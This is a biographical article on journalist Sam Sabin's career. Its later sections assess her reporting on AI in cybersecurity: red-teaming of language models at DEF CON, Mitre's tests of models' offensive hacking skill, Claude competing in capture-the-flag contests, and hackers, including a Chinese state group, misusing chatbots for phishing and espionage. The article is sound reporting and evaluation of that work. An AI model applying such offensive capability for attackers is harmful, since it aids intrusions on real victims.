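# Sam Sabin: career and reporting on cybersecurity and AI

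## From startup reporting to the cybersecurity beat, 2015 to July 2022

Sam Sabin is an American journalist who reports on cybersecurity from Washington for Axios, a news company best known for its email newsletters, and writes its weekly Future of Cybersecurity newsletter. She covers hacks and the people behind them, the government agencies that respond, the rules that Congress and regulators write, and cybersecurity companies. She started covering cybersecurity in the spring of 2021, though it was not the assignment she wanted, after almost five years of writing about startups, brands and technology policy.

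### Business journalism and local startups

Sabin graduated from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in May 2016. She had studied business journalism and political science there, according to the trade site Talking Biz News, and in her last year she directed investigations at the student newspaper. She also interned on the business desk of the Raleigh *News & Observer*. She first reported on technology in the summer of 2015, as an intern at the San Francisco bureau of the business broadcaster CNBC. The bureau had opened that summer, according to a speaker biography from the software company Splunk.

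Her own account of these years comes mainly from a long, friendly interview she gave in spring 2024 to Dave Reddy, who hosts a podcast for Big Valley Marketing, a communications firm for technology companies. She was speaking from memory, in some cases about events nine years earlier. She told Reddy that she had been the bureau's first intern and that CNBC let her run a whole series on women in technology. By then she knew she wanted to cover technology, but not how. She wanted to write about its consequences and had no interest in product news or gadgets.

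After graduating, she applied for what she remembers as hundreds of jobs, fellowships and internships, and most of the replies came from Washington. By October 2016 she was at DC Inno, a sister site of the *Washington Business Journal* that covered local startups, the venture capitalists who fund them, and firms hoping to sell to the federal government. She had to write two to three stories a day and a newsletter every afternoon. She also appeared on panels at the site's events and, at 22, supervised an intern. The site had no dedicated editors, so reporters edited one another, and she sometimes corrected copy from a colleague in Minnesota. By her estimate, only two or three reporters in the city covered its startups full time. She counts the job among the most stressful she has had, though she told Reddy that it gave her far more opportunities than most reporters get in a first job.

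### Polls and technology policy at Morning Consult

She left DC Inno on May 8, 2018, and started eight days later at Morning Consult, a polling firm that then also ran a newsroom. In a statement to Talking Biz News, she said she looked forward to "data-driven storytelling" and a national audience. She first covered media, marketing and technology companies for the brands team and wrote a morning newsletter. The European Union's data protection law had just taken effect and California was passing its own, so her reporting on marketers soon led her to write about privacy. Sabin was already doing part of the technology policy reporter's job when that reporter left. She took over the job in January 2019, writing two newsletters a day, morning and afternoon, and covering anything in Washington that touched technology or telecoms (Roush, 2019, *Morning Consult’s Sabin moving to new beat*).

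Most of Sabin's Morning Consult stories start from one of the firm's own surveys. *64% of Adults OK With Law Enforcement’s Use of Facial Recognition Software* (Sabin, 2018), written at the end of August 2018 while she was still on the brands team, reports on a poll of 2,201 American adults. The American Civil Liberties Union had recently run photographs of lawmakers through Rekognition, Amazon's face-matching tool, which wrongly matched 28 of them with people whom police had arrested. Sabin included Amazon's reply that the testers had set the tool's confidence threshold at 80 percent, while the company advises police to use 95. The 64 percent in the headline is the most favourable figure in the story. Only 47 percent supported facial recognition in general, while 23 percent opposed it, and opposition among Hispanic adults reached 33 percent. In her opening sentence, Sabin noted the tension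 between approving of police searches and disliking government access to the photographs those searches depend on. About half of adults disliked the idea of federal or state governments having access to photographs of them.

In April 2020 Apple and Google were about to release software for contact-tracing apps, which warn people who have been near someone infected with Covid-19. In Morning Consult's *Agencies Lead Big Tech by Double Digits on Trust* (2020), Sabin reported that 55 percent of adults had at least some trust in university researchers to build an effective app and 54 percent in federal agencies, but only 41 percent in large technology companies. For keeping the data secure, the figure for the companies was 35 percent. She also interviewed Lorrie Cranor, a privacy researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, about how the apps' designs affect privacy. One kind of system reconstructs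 where each identifiable phone has been, which Cranor considered the most extreme violation of privacy. In another, a phone records only which other phones came near it, and sends out codes when the owner of one of them tests positive. The interview added this distinction, which a poll question about "an app" cannot capture. Sabin also reported that discomfort with companies sharing location data with the government was unchanged after it moved from 57 to 59 percent in a month, which is the right description for a poll with a two-point margin of error.

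A year later, in Morning Consult's *States Are Moving on Privacy Bills* (April 27, 2021), she reported that 83 percent of registered voters wanted Congress to prioritize passing a national privacy law, up from 78 percent in November 2018. That figure combines voters who called it a "top" priority with those who called it "important, but lower", so it shows broad support more than urgency. Support was similar among Democrats (86 percent) and Republicans (81 percent). At least 20 states had introduced privacy bills that year and Virginia had passed one, but in Congress she identified only one comprehensive bill and no hearing on the subject since the previous September.

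### Politico and the Colonial Pipeline attack

Politico, the Washington political news company, then hired her to co-write Morning Cybersecurity, its daily newsletter for paying subscribers, which Talking Biz News called Morning Cyber. The trade site later placed her arrival in "early 2021". *Politico cybersecurity reporter Sabin is departing* (Roush, 2022) reprinted her July 2022 farewell, in which she thanked readers for "these last 15 months", which would mean she started in April. But her privacy story ran at the end of April and used a poll from the middle of that month, and she told Reddy that she began at Politico in the same week as the Colonial Pipeline hack, which stopped the pipeline on May 7. A start in the first half of May fits best, if she rounded up slightly to 15 months.

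Sabin had interviewed for several jobs at Politico without knowing where the editors would put her. At Morning Consult she had avoided cybersecurity, which felt to her like a different subject from privacy, and she had what she called "a baby meltdown" when she learned it would be her beat at Politico. She took the job because she knew people there and thought it was time to try something new.

The timing made it harder, because a group called DarkSide had used ransomware against Colonial. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until the owner pays, and many gangs now also steal the data and threaten to publish it. Colonial's pipeline carried about 100 million gallons of fuel a day, 45 percent of what the East Coast needed, according to *Unsupervised Learning Newsletter No. 280* (Miessler, 2021). The hackers also took nearly 100 gigabytes of data. Drivers queued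 for petrol, and within the week President Joe Biden had signed an order on federal cybersecurity, according to *Cyber Week in Review* (Segal, 2021).

Sabin, new to the beat, kept hearing the phrase "operational technology" and did not know what it meant. It refers to the computers and controls that run physical equipment such as pumps, valves and turbines, while information technology handles email and invoices. The distinction mattered that week. In *Ransomware Shuts Down US Pipeline*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2021) first described an attack that had shut down a pipeline, then added two days later that the hackers seemed to have hit the billing system and not the pipeline itself. A reporter who missed the difference would have told readers that criminals had seized control of the fuel supply. Sabin says she learned by searching Google and asking sources beginners' questions,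 including why they kept using that term. She still thinks the field is needlessly technical. By June 30 she was explaining on Politico's technology podcast how a ransomware attack unfolds (Politico, 2021).

In the newsletter from those first weeks, Sabin was already looking for the next development. On May 24, Sabin (2021), in *Biden’s spotty cyber roster*, noted that the administration had faced three major cyber incidents in five months while its nominees for national cyber director and for head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) still awaited confirmation hearings. CISA helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure. Her second item considered what two sentences in a Treasury tax proposal might mean for ransomware. The proposal would require companies to report cryptocurrency transactions above $10,000. Victims usually pay in cryptocurrency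 (Colonial had paid $4.4 million in Bitcoin), and many never disclose it, so the tax authorities could end up as the "de-facto regulator for ransomware payments". It is a clever reading, which she marked as speculative, and she pointed out that companies could look for loopholes. The one outside expert she quoted on it, though, ran a firm that specialises in ransomware.

By mid-December, Sabin was covering a wider range of topics. For *Washington's cybersecurity wish list for 2022* (Sabin, 2021), she asked former officials, researchers and industry figures what they wanted from the new year. Their main priorities included a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents to the government, which had just been dropped from the annual defence bill. The same edition covered a critical flaw that researchers had found in Log4j, free logging software used in products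 from Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and many others. The Apache foundation, which hosts the project, released a fix on the day of the disclosure, but every user had to install it, and many did not know whether their systems contained the code. Sabin reported that three volunteers maintained Log4j. She also explained the remedy that CISA's director favoured, a "software bill of materials", which is a list of a product's software components that would let a company check whether it was exposed.

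### Technology policy compared with cybersecurity

In 2024, Sabin told Big Valley Marketing's host that cybersecurity, the subject she had dreaded, turned out to be clearer than technology policy. Policy reporting kept leading her to questions without a settled answer, such as whether a company had broken antitrust law or whether Facebook was evil, and she said she was not a judge. In cybersecurity, by contrast, a bad actor breaks into a system and everybody else tries to keep them out. She also liked the pace, since Congress was passing security laws in her first year and still had not passed a national privacy law three years later.

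This is a fair description of the break-in itself, since hardly anyone defends DarkSide. But it is easier to know that an adversary exists than to know who it is, and Sabin partly acknowledges this when she speaks of knowing "who the adversary maybe is". The FBI named DarkSide within days, but it was less clear whether the group answered to Moscow. The University of Southern California's election-security project (2021) reported that many observers did not regard DarkSide as a state group, although experts tied it to Russian criminals who often work under contract for Russian intelligence. A group's ties to a state affect whether a government should respond with police, sanctions or its own hackers. Sabin's December newsletter dealt with this problem in an item on why Biden's ransomware talks with Vladimir Putin would probably not survive an invasion of Ukraine. The Log4j story, when she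 took it up, was mostly about maintenance and hardly about an adversary.

What governments and companies should do about security is as contested as anything on her old beat. In May 2021, Sabin described the debate over banning ransom payments. Supporters argue that attacks will dwindle without the money, while critics expect criminals to find other ways to pressure victims, such as releasing sensitive data. Voters were divided too. Morning Consult's *Most Voters Say Ransomware Attacks Are a ‘Major’ Problem* (2021) covered a July poll, conducted with Politico, in which 38 percent thought companies should pay if an attack severely disrupted goods or services and 33 percent thought they should never pay. Yet 63 percent called ransomware a major problem, with almost no difference between the parties. Her privacy polls similarly found wide agreement that there was a problem but none on how to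 fix it.

Her point about pace is the stronger one. The incident-reporting requirement that was dropped from the defence bill in December 2021 became law in March 2022, whereas large majorities for a privacy law had not produced one at the federal level. She also called privacy and cybersecurity "two sides of the same coin" and regretted that so few reporters move between them. Politico's managers had apparently reached a similar view, because they combined technology and cybersecurity coverage into one team in January 2022 (Roush, 2022, *Politico merges tech and cyber teams, hires deputy editor*).

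### Leaving Politico

Sabin was burning out on the format of Morning Cybersecurity. Subscribers followed the news closely and didn't need a summary, so every item had to move a story forward. She told Reddy that she was writing three forward-looking stories every day, "and that is why I lasted one year". She looked for other jobs inside Politico and would have stayed if one had worked out.

She had applied for various jobs at Axios through most of her career. In 2022 she saw a cybersecurity job on its careers page and applied. The job appealed to her partly because Axios had a more general readership, and she could explain the terms that had baffled her the year before. Her departure from Politico became public on July 12. Six days later, Roush (2022) reported in *Axios hires Politico’s Sabin to cover cybersecurity* that she would write Codebook, a newsletter that Axios planned to relaunch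 in August.

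## Writing Codebook, August 2022 to February 2025

Axios had published a newsletter called Codebook before Sabin arrived. Zach Dorfman of the Aspen Institute wrote it weekly in early 2021, and Axios lists his last edition under March 3 of that year. Sabin's first edition went out on August 16, 2022. She wrote it on Tuesdays and Fridays, usually at about 1,400 words an edition, until the end of February 2025.

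In *Axios Codebook*, Sabin (2022) told her new readers that "cyber news is littered with technical language and insider jargon", which made it too easy for outsiders to ignore major hacks. She asked them to call her out whenever she used a term they didn't know. She wrote that she was most interested in hacks and regulation that affect critical infrastructure, in state-backed and ransomware groups, and in abuses of data privacy, which had been part of her old beat.

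### The first lead story

Her first lead story, though, was about which of three officials a company should call during a major cyberattack, a problem that mostly bothers insiders. Chris Inglis was the national cyber director, Jen Easterly ran CISA, and Anne Neuberger was the deputy national security adviser for cyber at the National Security Council. Two of the three jobs were created in 2021.

Axios reporters write in a house format called Smart Brevity, made up of short bullet points under fixed labels. Under "Why it matters", Sabin wrote that the executives, former officials and lobbyists who regularly talk to the three still could not tell who did what. She used "The big picture" to credit President Biden with rebuilding what Donald Trump's White House had cut, and "Yes, but" to return to the confusion. Under "Catch up quick", she explained that the confusion arose because Congress had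 created the national cyber director's office without expecting the White House to add Neuberger's job as well.

The original reporting came mostly under "Between the lines". Sabin consulted six people, a mix of former government officials and industry government-affairs staff, and they disagreed. Mark Montgomery, a former Senate aide, spoke on the record and wanted Inglis's office to handle domestic matters alongside CISA while the Council handled international ones. Three industry sources wanted Inglis, not Neuberger, to be the government's only public face in a crisis. Sabin gave them anonymity and told readers it was because they were discussing private conversations with the White House.

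That is a good enough reason to withhold names, but readers also needed to know what kind of company these people worked for and what they wanted from either official. Sabin interviewed Easterly for the story and Inglis for a companion item, but she did not quote Neuberger, whom her anonymous sources wanted to step back. She also wrote that "most experts" gave the trio high marks, without naming any of them. The companion item is in some ways more informative. Inglis told her that his office had received no money from Congress until November 2021 and had not hired in earnest until February, which would explain some of the confusion even if there were no rivalry.

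Sabin told Big Valley Marketing in 2024 that Smart Brevity was hard at first but she now writes much faster. When writing elsewhere, she would write a thousand words, cut 500, and realise she had been "writing in a circle" before she found the story. With bullet points, she does not have to worry about transitions, so she concentrates on a strong first sentence, why the story matters, and which details a newcomer needs. She usually settled the main story days ahead and kept the rest of the newsletter open for late news.

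Dropping transitions has a drawback, since writing one often forces a writer to work out how one fact bears on the next. "Yes, but" is more useful because it pushes a reporter to find at least one objection to every story, although fatal and trivial objections tend to get the same two lines.

### Former officials and conference stages

Many of the people Sabin quotes used to work in government and now work for law firms, consultancies or security companies. In March 2024, federal prosecutors had just indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI secrets for two Chinese companies. For her lead in Axios (2024) on spies at AI developers, Sabin interviewed and named former officials from the Pentagon, the Justice Department and the White House. Andrew Grotto, who had worked on cybersecurity in the White House under Barack Obama and Trump, said AI might be a more tempting target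 than chips because a thief can use stolen code quickly but still has to build a chip from a stolen design. The story doesn't mention that running a large model also takes many chips. John Carlin, formerly of the Justice Department, told her that some smaller companies had not thought about the problem. By then he was a law firm partner who advised companies on it, so he knew the subject well but also had a professional interest in their worrying about it.

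She met other sources at press events. In May 2024, a Microsoft executive briefed a small group of reporters on the company's efforts to win back federal customers after a Chinese hack, and Axios (2024) led with that. The RSA Conference, the industry's large annual meeting in San Francisco, offers a week of such access. In 2023, Sabin moderated a panel there, attended roundtables, interviewed an official on stage and collected remarks for an "Overheard at RSA" column. Google also told Axios first about a plan to open its security products to competitors' tools.

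She returned to the three cyber chiefs that week. Inglis had left, and other reporters had written about bickering between two senior White House officials. At a press roundtable, Kemba Walden, the acting director, said of herself and Neuberger, "We're two grownups working in the White House on the same issue." In Axios (2023) on April 28, Sabin judged that the administration had presented a clear division of labour for the first time, but she doubted whether it would hold. Unlike the August story, this one included a National Security Council statement about Neuberger's role.

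On stage, she interviewed Eric Goldstein, who led CISA's cybersecurity work. He said that, according to the government's best data, victims report only a quarter of cyber incidents to it. Only "a tiny fraction" of those reports contain technical data that investigators can use, because many organisations cannot see enough of what happens on their networks. The first figure should be treated with some caution because it depends on an estimate of unreported incidents, and Axios gave no method. CISA was also writing the rules for the 2022 incident-reporting law, with its 72-hour deadline, and a low reporting rate was the best argument for strict rules.

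### From ChatGPT hype to measured results

OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Axios was soon covering how criminals might use it. Security researchers had already gotten it to write phishing emails, which trick people into clicking a malicious link or giving up a password. But users still needed some knowledge of coding and of attacks to spot its mistakes, according to Axios' *Hackers could get help from the new AI chatbot* (2023). A week later, Axios' *Hackers are already abusing ChatGPT to write malware* (2023) reported that criminals were using it, citing three cases that the security company Check Point had found on underground forums in December. Both stories ended with an invitation to subscribe to Codebook.

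The three cases were modest. Check Point Research's *OPWNAI Cybercriminals Starting to Use ChatGPT* describes one forum member who was showing others how to build an online black market. The code he posted as an example fetched current cryptocurrency prices, which is an ordinary programming task. The cases were good evidence that criminals were curious about ChatGPT but weak evidence that it let them do anything new. Axios added that it was too soon to say how much they would rely on it.

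By the RSA conference in April 2023, security companies were adding chatbots to many of their products. In the lead of her April 25 story, Sabin described most of the new products as "pretty simple" (Axios, 2023). A Google Cloud executive told her that it would have been "very strange" to turn up without generative AI when everyone else was talking about it, which helps explain why there were so many launches. Avivah Litan, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, warned that buyers cannot see what such a tool is doing or whether it works as advertised, and said they should ask the seller for specific examples and metrics.

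Three days later, Sabin reported that people at the conference were already tired of the ChatGPT hype. John Dwyer, head of research at IBM's X-Force security unit, told Axios that he did not think attackers could "automate cybercrime" yet. That April 2023 assessment is now out of date. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that by August 2026 hackers of all skill levels were developing attacks with AI.

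Dwyer's company, IBM, produced one of the first measurements. Its researchers sent phishing emails to about 1,600 employees of a health care company, and Sabin led with the results in Axios (2023) on October 24. Half of the employees received an email written by IBM's professionals, and 14 percent of them clicked the link. The other half received one written by ChatGPT, and 11 percent clicked. The professionals usually need about 16 hours to research and write such an email, while the team got a usable one from ChatGPT in five minutes.

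With roughly 800 people in each group, the gap comes to about two dozen clicks, which chance could plausibly produce, so the test doesn't show that humans still wrote better phishing emails. It doesn't show that ChatGPT had caught up either, because IBM compared only one email from each at a single company. Two more clients had signed up but withdrew when they saw ChatGPT's message, because they feared that too many employees would fall for it. The time saved is the more important result, but it is also limited because, as Sabin reported, experts in manipulating people had written the prompts. She concluded that ChatGPT would probably speed up experienced hackers without giving beginners new skills.

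In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI named groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that had been using chatbots. Most of the uses were clerical. A North Korean group, for example, had looked up which think tanks to target and drafted emails to academics, according to Axios' *Nation-state hackers are already using AI chatbots* (2024). Neither company had seen anyone program a model to carry out an attack on its own. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) described the benefit to hackers as "limited, incremental capabilities". OpenAI had an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it could judge only the accounts it had caught. Axios went further and predicted, without attributing the view to anyone, that an AI-enabled cyberwar "probably won't be here anytime soon". The evidence covered only what hackers were doing that winter, so it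 could not support a forecast.

Shortly before RSA 2024, Sabin told Big Valley Marketing that the conference would "begrudgingly" be all about AI. People had mostly made predictions the year before, and she hoped this time for a "concrete grounded conversation" about what attackers and defenders had done with the technology.

She got mostly product launches at the conference. She opened her last lead story from it, in Axios (2024) on May 10, with the prospect that AI tools could soon fight off attacks without human help. She described four new products but gave no measured results for any of them, so Litan's advice from the previous spring still applied. The best evidence in the story contradicted the opening claim and came from Ashok Banerjee, an engineering executive at Trellix, one of the four companies. He told her that the industry was not ready to hand defence over to AI, because a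 system that is right 99 percent of the time can still do serious damage with the other 1 percent.

### Public AI contests at DEF CON

Sabin also covered DEF CON, the hacker convention held in Las Vegas each August. In 2023 it hosted what was probably the largest public test of language models up to then, with support from the White House and from developers including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The organisers called it red-teaming, the security industry's word for attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Sabin reported in Axios (2023) on August 11 that they expected about 3,500 people. Each would get 50 minutes at one of 156 terminals, a randomly assigned model and a list of challenges. They could also check the models' claims against a local copy of Wikipedia.

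She explained that much of the contest concerned "embedded harms", flaws that appear in a model without anyone trying to trick it into bad behaviour. Her reporting was more careful than her headline, in which the hackers would throw "the world's cyber arsenal" at the models. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told her that his company wanted outsiders there because knowledge of the most advanced models was "locked up within a small number of well-funded private companies".

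Sabin wrote as the contest was starting, when the organisers planned to withhold the results until they had removed private data and unpatched flaws. Bond later reported for NPR that more than 2,000 people took part. That made it a large test, but turnout was well below the forecast. A year later, in Axios (2024) on August 23, Sabin covered a competition run by the nonprofit Humane Intelligence and a federal standards agency that let anyone in the United States look for flaws in AI office software.

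Sabin was at DEF CON again in 2024, and Black Hat, the more corporate conference held in the same week, listed her as a speaker. The main AI event that year was the semifinal of a two-year contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for systems that use language models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. DARPA and a federal health research agency planted flaws in copies of real projects, ran about 40 entries on them, and scored each on how many flaws it found and fixed. Together the systems found 22 flaws and repaired 15 without human help, according to Axios' *Inside the U.S. competition to create AI security tools* (2024).

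Axios called automatic repair "nearly a reality", which was generous given those numbers. The article does not give the number of planted flaws, so readers cannot tell whether 22 was most of them or a few. It also does not mention false alarms, which matter to anyone who has to act on the output. It does note that none of the flawed code had ever been in use. It reports 12,500 "visitors" to the contest's exhibition, but DARPA (2024) had counted "visits", which may include people who came more than once.

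Neuberger, whom Sabin had not quoted in 2022, told Axios that the White House was working with the Energy Department to get some of the tools into energy companies. This optimism proved fairly accurate. When the contest ended in August 2025, Sabin (2025) reported in *Axios Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* that many of the tools were already freely available.

### What worried her in 2024

Dave Reddy of Big Valley Marketing asked Sabin what people should fear most, a question she tries not to ask others because it is hard to answer. She named two things, neither of which depended on AI.

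The first was Chinese hackers' access to critical infrastructure, especially water and electricity. That April she had led Axios (2024) with a story on Volt Typhoon, a Chinese group that had kept access to some American networks for at least five years. An analyst at Mandiant, Google's threat intelligence unit, told her that many of the group's methods are relatively easy for any skilled hacker. Defending against them is harder because the United States has at least 150,000 separate water systems, and each operator would have to update its software and reset its passwords. Sabin told Reddy she was optimistic because officials and executives readily accept that the problem is real, which she called "half the battle". Her Volt Typhoon story suggests that finding the money and coordinating the work is much harder.

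Her second worry was ordinary scams. In a "pig-butchering" scam, a stranger sends a text that seems meant for someone else, starts a friendly conversation, and eventually talks the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Victims are often too embarrassed to speak about it, and a $5,000 loss that is serious for them is small for the police. In March 2024, she had reported FBI figures in Axios (2024) showing that Americans lost about $1.3 billion in 2023 to people posing as government officials or technical support.

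She also worried about frightening people too much. If reporters keep describing an apocalypse, she said, readers will go numb or decide that they can do nothing, when they can do a lot to prepare. Her stories often include steps readers can take. She ended the Volt Typhoon piece with federal advice on login security and network logs. In Axios (2025) the following February, she noted that basic measures such as changing default passwords could have stopped many attacks on infrastructure. Some Codebook headlines were more alarming than the articles under them, with the Chinese threat described as "never-ending" and ChatGPT's phishing emails as "already scary good".

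Sabin was not using AI in her own work at the time. She told Big Valley Marketing that she preferred to wait and see how new technology worked for other people, including how secure it was. She had tried planning trips with ChatGPT and got the answer that she could cross Texas in five hours. She said Axios had told its staff that it would probably never have AI write full stories, but some teams were testing it for captions and for the image descriptions that screen readers read aloud. She thought newsrooms already publishing AI-written stories had moved too early. She left open changing her mind about using AI herself, and told Reddy to call her in a year.

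### The last edition

In the last *Axios Codebook*, on February 28, 2025, Sabin (2025) examined a dispute over the terms AI "safety" and AI "security." Britain had just renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and both Britain and the United States had declined to sign an international declaration on "inclusive" and "ethical" AI. Experts agreed, she wrote, that AI security means protecting models from outside threats such as hacking and tampering, but they disagreed about what safety covers. For some it meant only that a system works reliably, as when a self-driving car stops at a red light, while others included bias and deepfakes. A government that replaces "safety" with "security" may therefore drop some of the work, though she could not yet tell which parts.

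Under "Reality check", Sabin quoted Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer. He thought the change might matter little because earlier efforts had been "largely ineffective anyway". Sabin offered no other evidence for this view.

The same edition carried her onstage interview with Chris Krebs, the former CISA director whose firing by tweet she had recalled in her first lead story. CISA had just cut more than 130 jobs. Krebs told her that the federal cyber defenders he had spoken to were staying because they believed in the work, and that some had turned down better-paid jobs he had offered them.

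## Reporting tests of AI hacking ability, March 2025 to March 2026

The first issue of *Future of Cybersecurity*, Codebook's weekly successor, came out on Tuesday, March 4, 2025, four days after the last Codebook. In it, Sabin (2025) told readers that she was now based in the San Francisco Bay Area after close to a decade in Washington. She was writing for executives learning to fend off hackers, officials trying to help them, and anyone curious about what hackers were doing. The newsletter was meant more for "the smart professional" than Codebook, which was meant to attract outsiders put off by jargon.

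She added two weekly sections, one with a practical tip from a security expert and one on a hacking technique revealed in the past week. She also planned one series on executives' odder predictions and another on lessons from past incidents. Extra editions, called Thought Bubbles, would cover big news between the regular Tuesday editions. She named AI-driven threats as a core subject, alongside Washington politics and cyber warfare. That day's edition led with a reported order to US Cyber Command to stop planning operations against Russia, and AI hacking was the fourth item.

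### Mitre's test of DeepSeek-R1

In the fourth item, Sabin covered tests by researchers at Mitre, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government. Sabin reported that R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese startup DeepSeek, correctly answered more than 90 percent of their questions about offensive hacking, a higher share than any other model they had tested.

*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of test, and R1 scored above 90 percent on the multiple-choice one. Sabin called the score "nearly perfect" in one sentence and "perfect" in the next, perhaps because the test had two versions. R1 scored 100 percent on a 30-question version and 91.8 percent on a 183-question version, according to Cyber Security News' *MITRE Details New Framework OCCULT for Managing AI Security Threats*.

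Models did much worse when they had to apply their knowledge. In one exercise, they had to find the routes an intruder could take through a simulated company's user accounts, and a large version of Meta's Llama found about half of the most valuable targets. In another, they had to move from machine to machine without being noticed. A smaller Llama managed it in eight steps, but Cyber Security News reported that all the models set off three to five times as many alerts as human operators would.

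Sabin wrote that R1 had also adapted during a simulated attack, changing its plans and carrying them out as it went. The paper's abstract doesn't support that. In it, Kouremetis and colleagues mention R1 only for the multiple-choice test, and they credit Llama and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, with progress in the simulation.

Under "Reality check", Sabin noted that R1 took 31 minutes, far longer than OpenAI's GPT-4o, and concluded that AI hacking in real time was still "super limited — for now". According to Cyber Security News, GPT-4o took eight seconds and scored 85.2 percent. It isn't clear what the 31 minutes covered. If it was the whole 183-question test, R1 spent about ten seconds on each question, a delay that would hardly matter to hackers like Volt Typhoon, who stay inside a network for years. Sabin ended with a better caveat, that Mitre had yet to test whether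 R1 could exploit real vulnerabilities.

### Claude in student hacking contests

On August 5, 2025, Sabin led her newsletter with an exclusive about an AI model that had been entering capture-the-flag contests, in which players solve security puzzles to find hidden strings called flags. Mitre's researchers considered these all-or-nothing exercises a poor guide to real attacks and wanted to move away from them.

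The model was Anthropic's Claude. Keane Lucas, who worked on the company's red team, was about to present the experiment at DEF CON. He told Axios that he had started it on a whim in a hotel room that March, when he noticed that PicoCTF, a large contest for school and college students, had begun. He pasted the first challenge into the ordinary Claude chatbot. He had to download a tool, but Claude then solved the challenge immediately.

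Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* summed up the results by saying that Claude had been outperforming "nearly all of its human competitors in basic hacking competitions". Anthropic's own summary is more modest. Anthropic wrote that Claude often placed in the top 25 percent but "lagged behind the best human teams at the toughest challenges". It listed all seven contests:

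| Contest, 2025 | Claude's result | Position from the top |
|---|---|---|
| Western collegiate cyber defence, qualifier (February) | 10th of 28 | 36% |
| PicoCTF (March) | 297th of 10,460 | 3% |
| Hack the Box, AI against humans (March) | 30th of 161 | 19% |
| Western collegiate cyber defence, regional (March) | 6th of 9 | 67% |
| PlaidCTF (April) | solved nothing | – |
| DEF CON qualifier (April) | solved nothing | – |
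| Airbnb's contest for technology companies (June) | 39th of about 180 | 22% |

The two summaries agree on PicoCTF but on little else. Claude beat nearly every team there, although more than a third of the teams solved no challenges. Among those that solved at least one, it placed in the top 5 percent. At Hack the Box, 26 human teams finished ahead of it. Even Anthropic's "often" is slightly too strong for three contests out of seven.

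The word "basic" partly justifies Axios's description, since PlaidCTF and the DEF CON qualifier are among the hardest contests. About 70 percent of the teams at PlaidCTF also solved nothing. But Sabin mentioned neither failure, and she wrote that AI agents across the industry were reaching "near-expert levels" of offensive work. She had some evidence for that from another system, an agent called Xbow, which had just topped the leaderboard of HackerOne, a company that runs programmes paying people to report flaws. For Claude, the most relevant results were from the two expert contests in April, where it solved nothing. Anthropic's written account came after the talk, so she may not have known about those results.

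She also reported that Lucas was moving a couch when one contest began and started Claude "a few minutes" late, and that Claude would otherwise have held first place for a while. The details match Hack the Box, where Anthropic put the delay at 32 minutes. Anthropic calculated that Claude would have placed first among the eight AI teams and 22nd overall if it had started on time. Claude kept pace with the fastest human team for about the first 17 minutes of play.

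Her caveats were sound but limited. Every AI team at Hack the Box got stuck on the last challenge. In one of the defence contests, a server greeted anyone who logged on with an animation of swimming fish drawn in text characters. A person would press two keys to stop it, but Claude let it run until it filled the limited amount of text that a model can work with at once. The system then summarised that text for a fresh copy of Claude, and the goal of logging on was lost.

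Anthropic's account also shows that Claude needed more help and preparation than the hotel-room anecdote suggests. At PicoCTF it made its slowest progress while a researcher was pasting in challenges by hand, and did far better once it had Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with many security tools. At Hack the Box, several copies worked on different challenges at the same time. A casual test with a chatbot would therefore have underestimated Claude's ability.

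A week later, after the conferences, Axios' *Cybersecurity's dual AI reality* (2025) reported that models were still poor at judging when someone was abusing a legitimate tool. Michael Sikorski of the security company Palo Alto Networks said that attackers would need enough money to pay the cloud bills for a group of agents. He also predicted that attackers would learn to break into a company and turn its own agents against it.

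### What an exclusive gives each side

In an exclusive, a source gives one outlet its material before any other. The reporter gets a head start and usually an interview, and other outlets may have to credit the story. The source chooses the reporter and the day, and can expect fuller coverage than a press release would get. The first account also tends to shape later ones. Readers often don't get a second opinion, because few outsiders have seen the material by then.

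The August 5, 2025, edition of Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* had three exclusives. Besides the Claude story, Sabin reported that Jen Easterly, the former CISA director, was joining an advisory board at the security company Huntress, and that the security executive Alex Stamos was joining the startup Corridor. Unlike the job news, the Claude story made a claim about what a model can do, which an independent expert could have helped confirm. Both people Sabin interviewed for it worked for Anthropic.

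A non-exclusive item in the same edition included a better test of its subject. Microsoft had announced Project Ire, an agent that identifies malicious software without human help. Sabin reported that nearly nine out of ten files it flagged were malicious. That figure alone would have made the tool seem nearly finished, but Sabin added, under "Yes, but", that it caught only about a quarter of the malicious files in the test.

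### Espionage and OpenAI's warning, November and December 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a spying operation that used Claude and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. It disclosed the operation in November. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) opened by saying that the dam had "officially broken" for foreign spies automating their attacks. Less than two years earlier, Axios had predicted that an AI-enabled cyberwar was probably some way off.

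The change of tone was based on a real event, but the opening went beyond it. It asked readers to imagine Chinese spies tampering with an American water system in a few clicks and said that this future was "no longer hypothetical", whereas Anthropic had reported espionage. Axios attributed to the company the claim that this was the first documented case of a "fully automated" attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) has a more careful title than that claim, since people can still take part in an operation that an AI orchestrates.

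OpenAI gave Axios its own warning on December 10, reported in *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). The main evidence was again a capture-the-flag exercise, on which GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model specialised for programming, scored 76 percent in November. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's red team, had told Sabin in August that models would soon get "a lot, lot better" at such tasks, and these scores matched his prediction.

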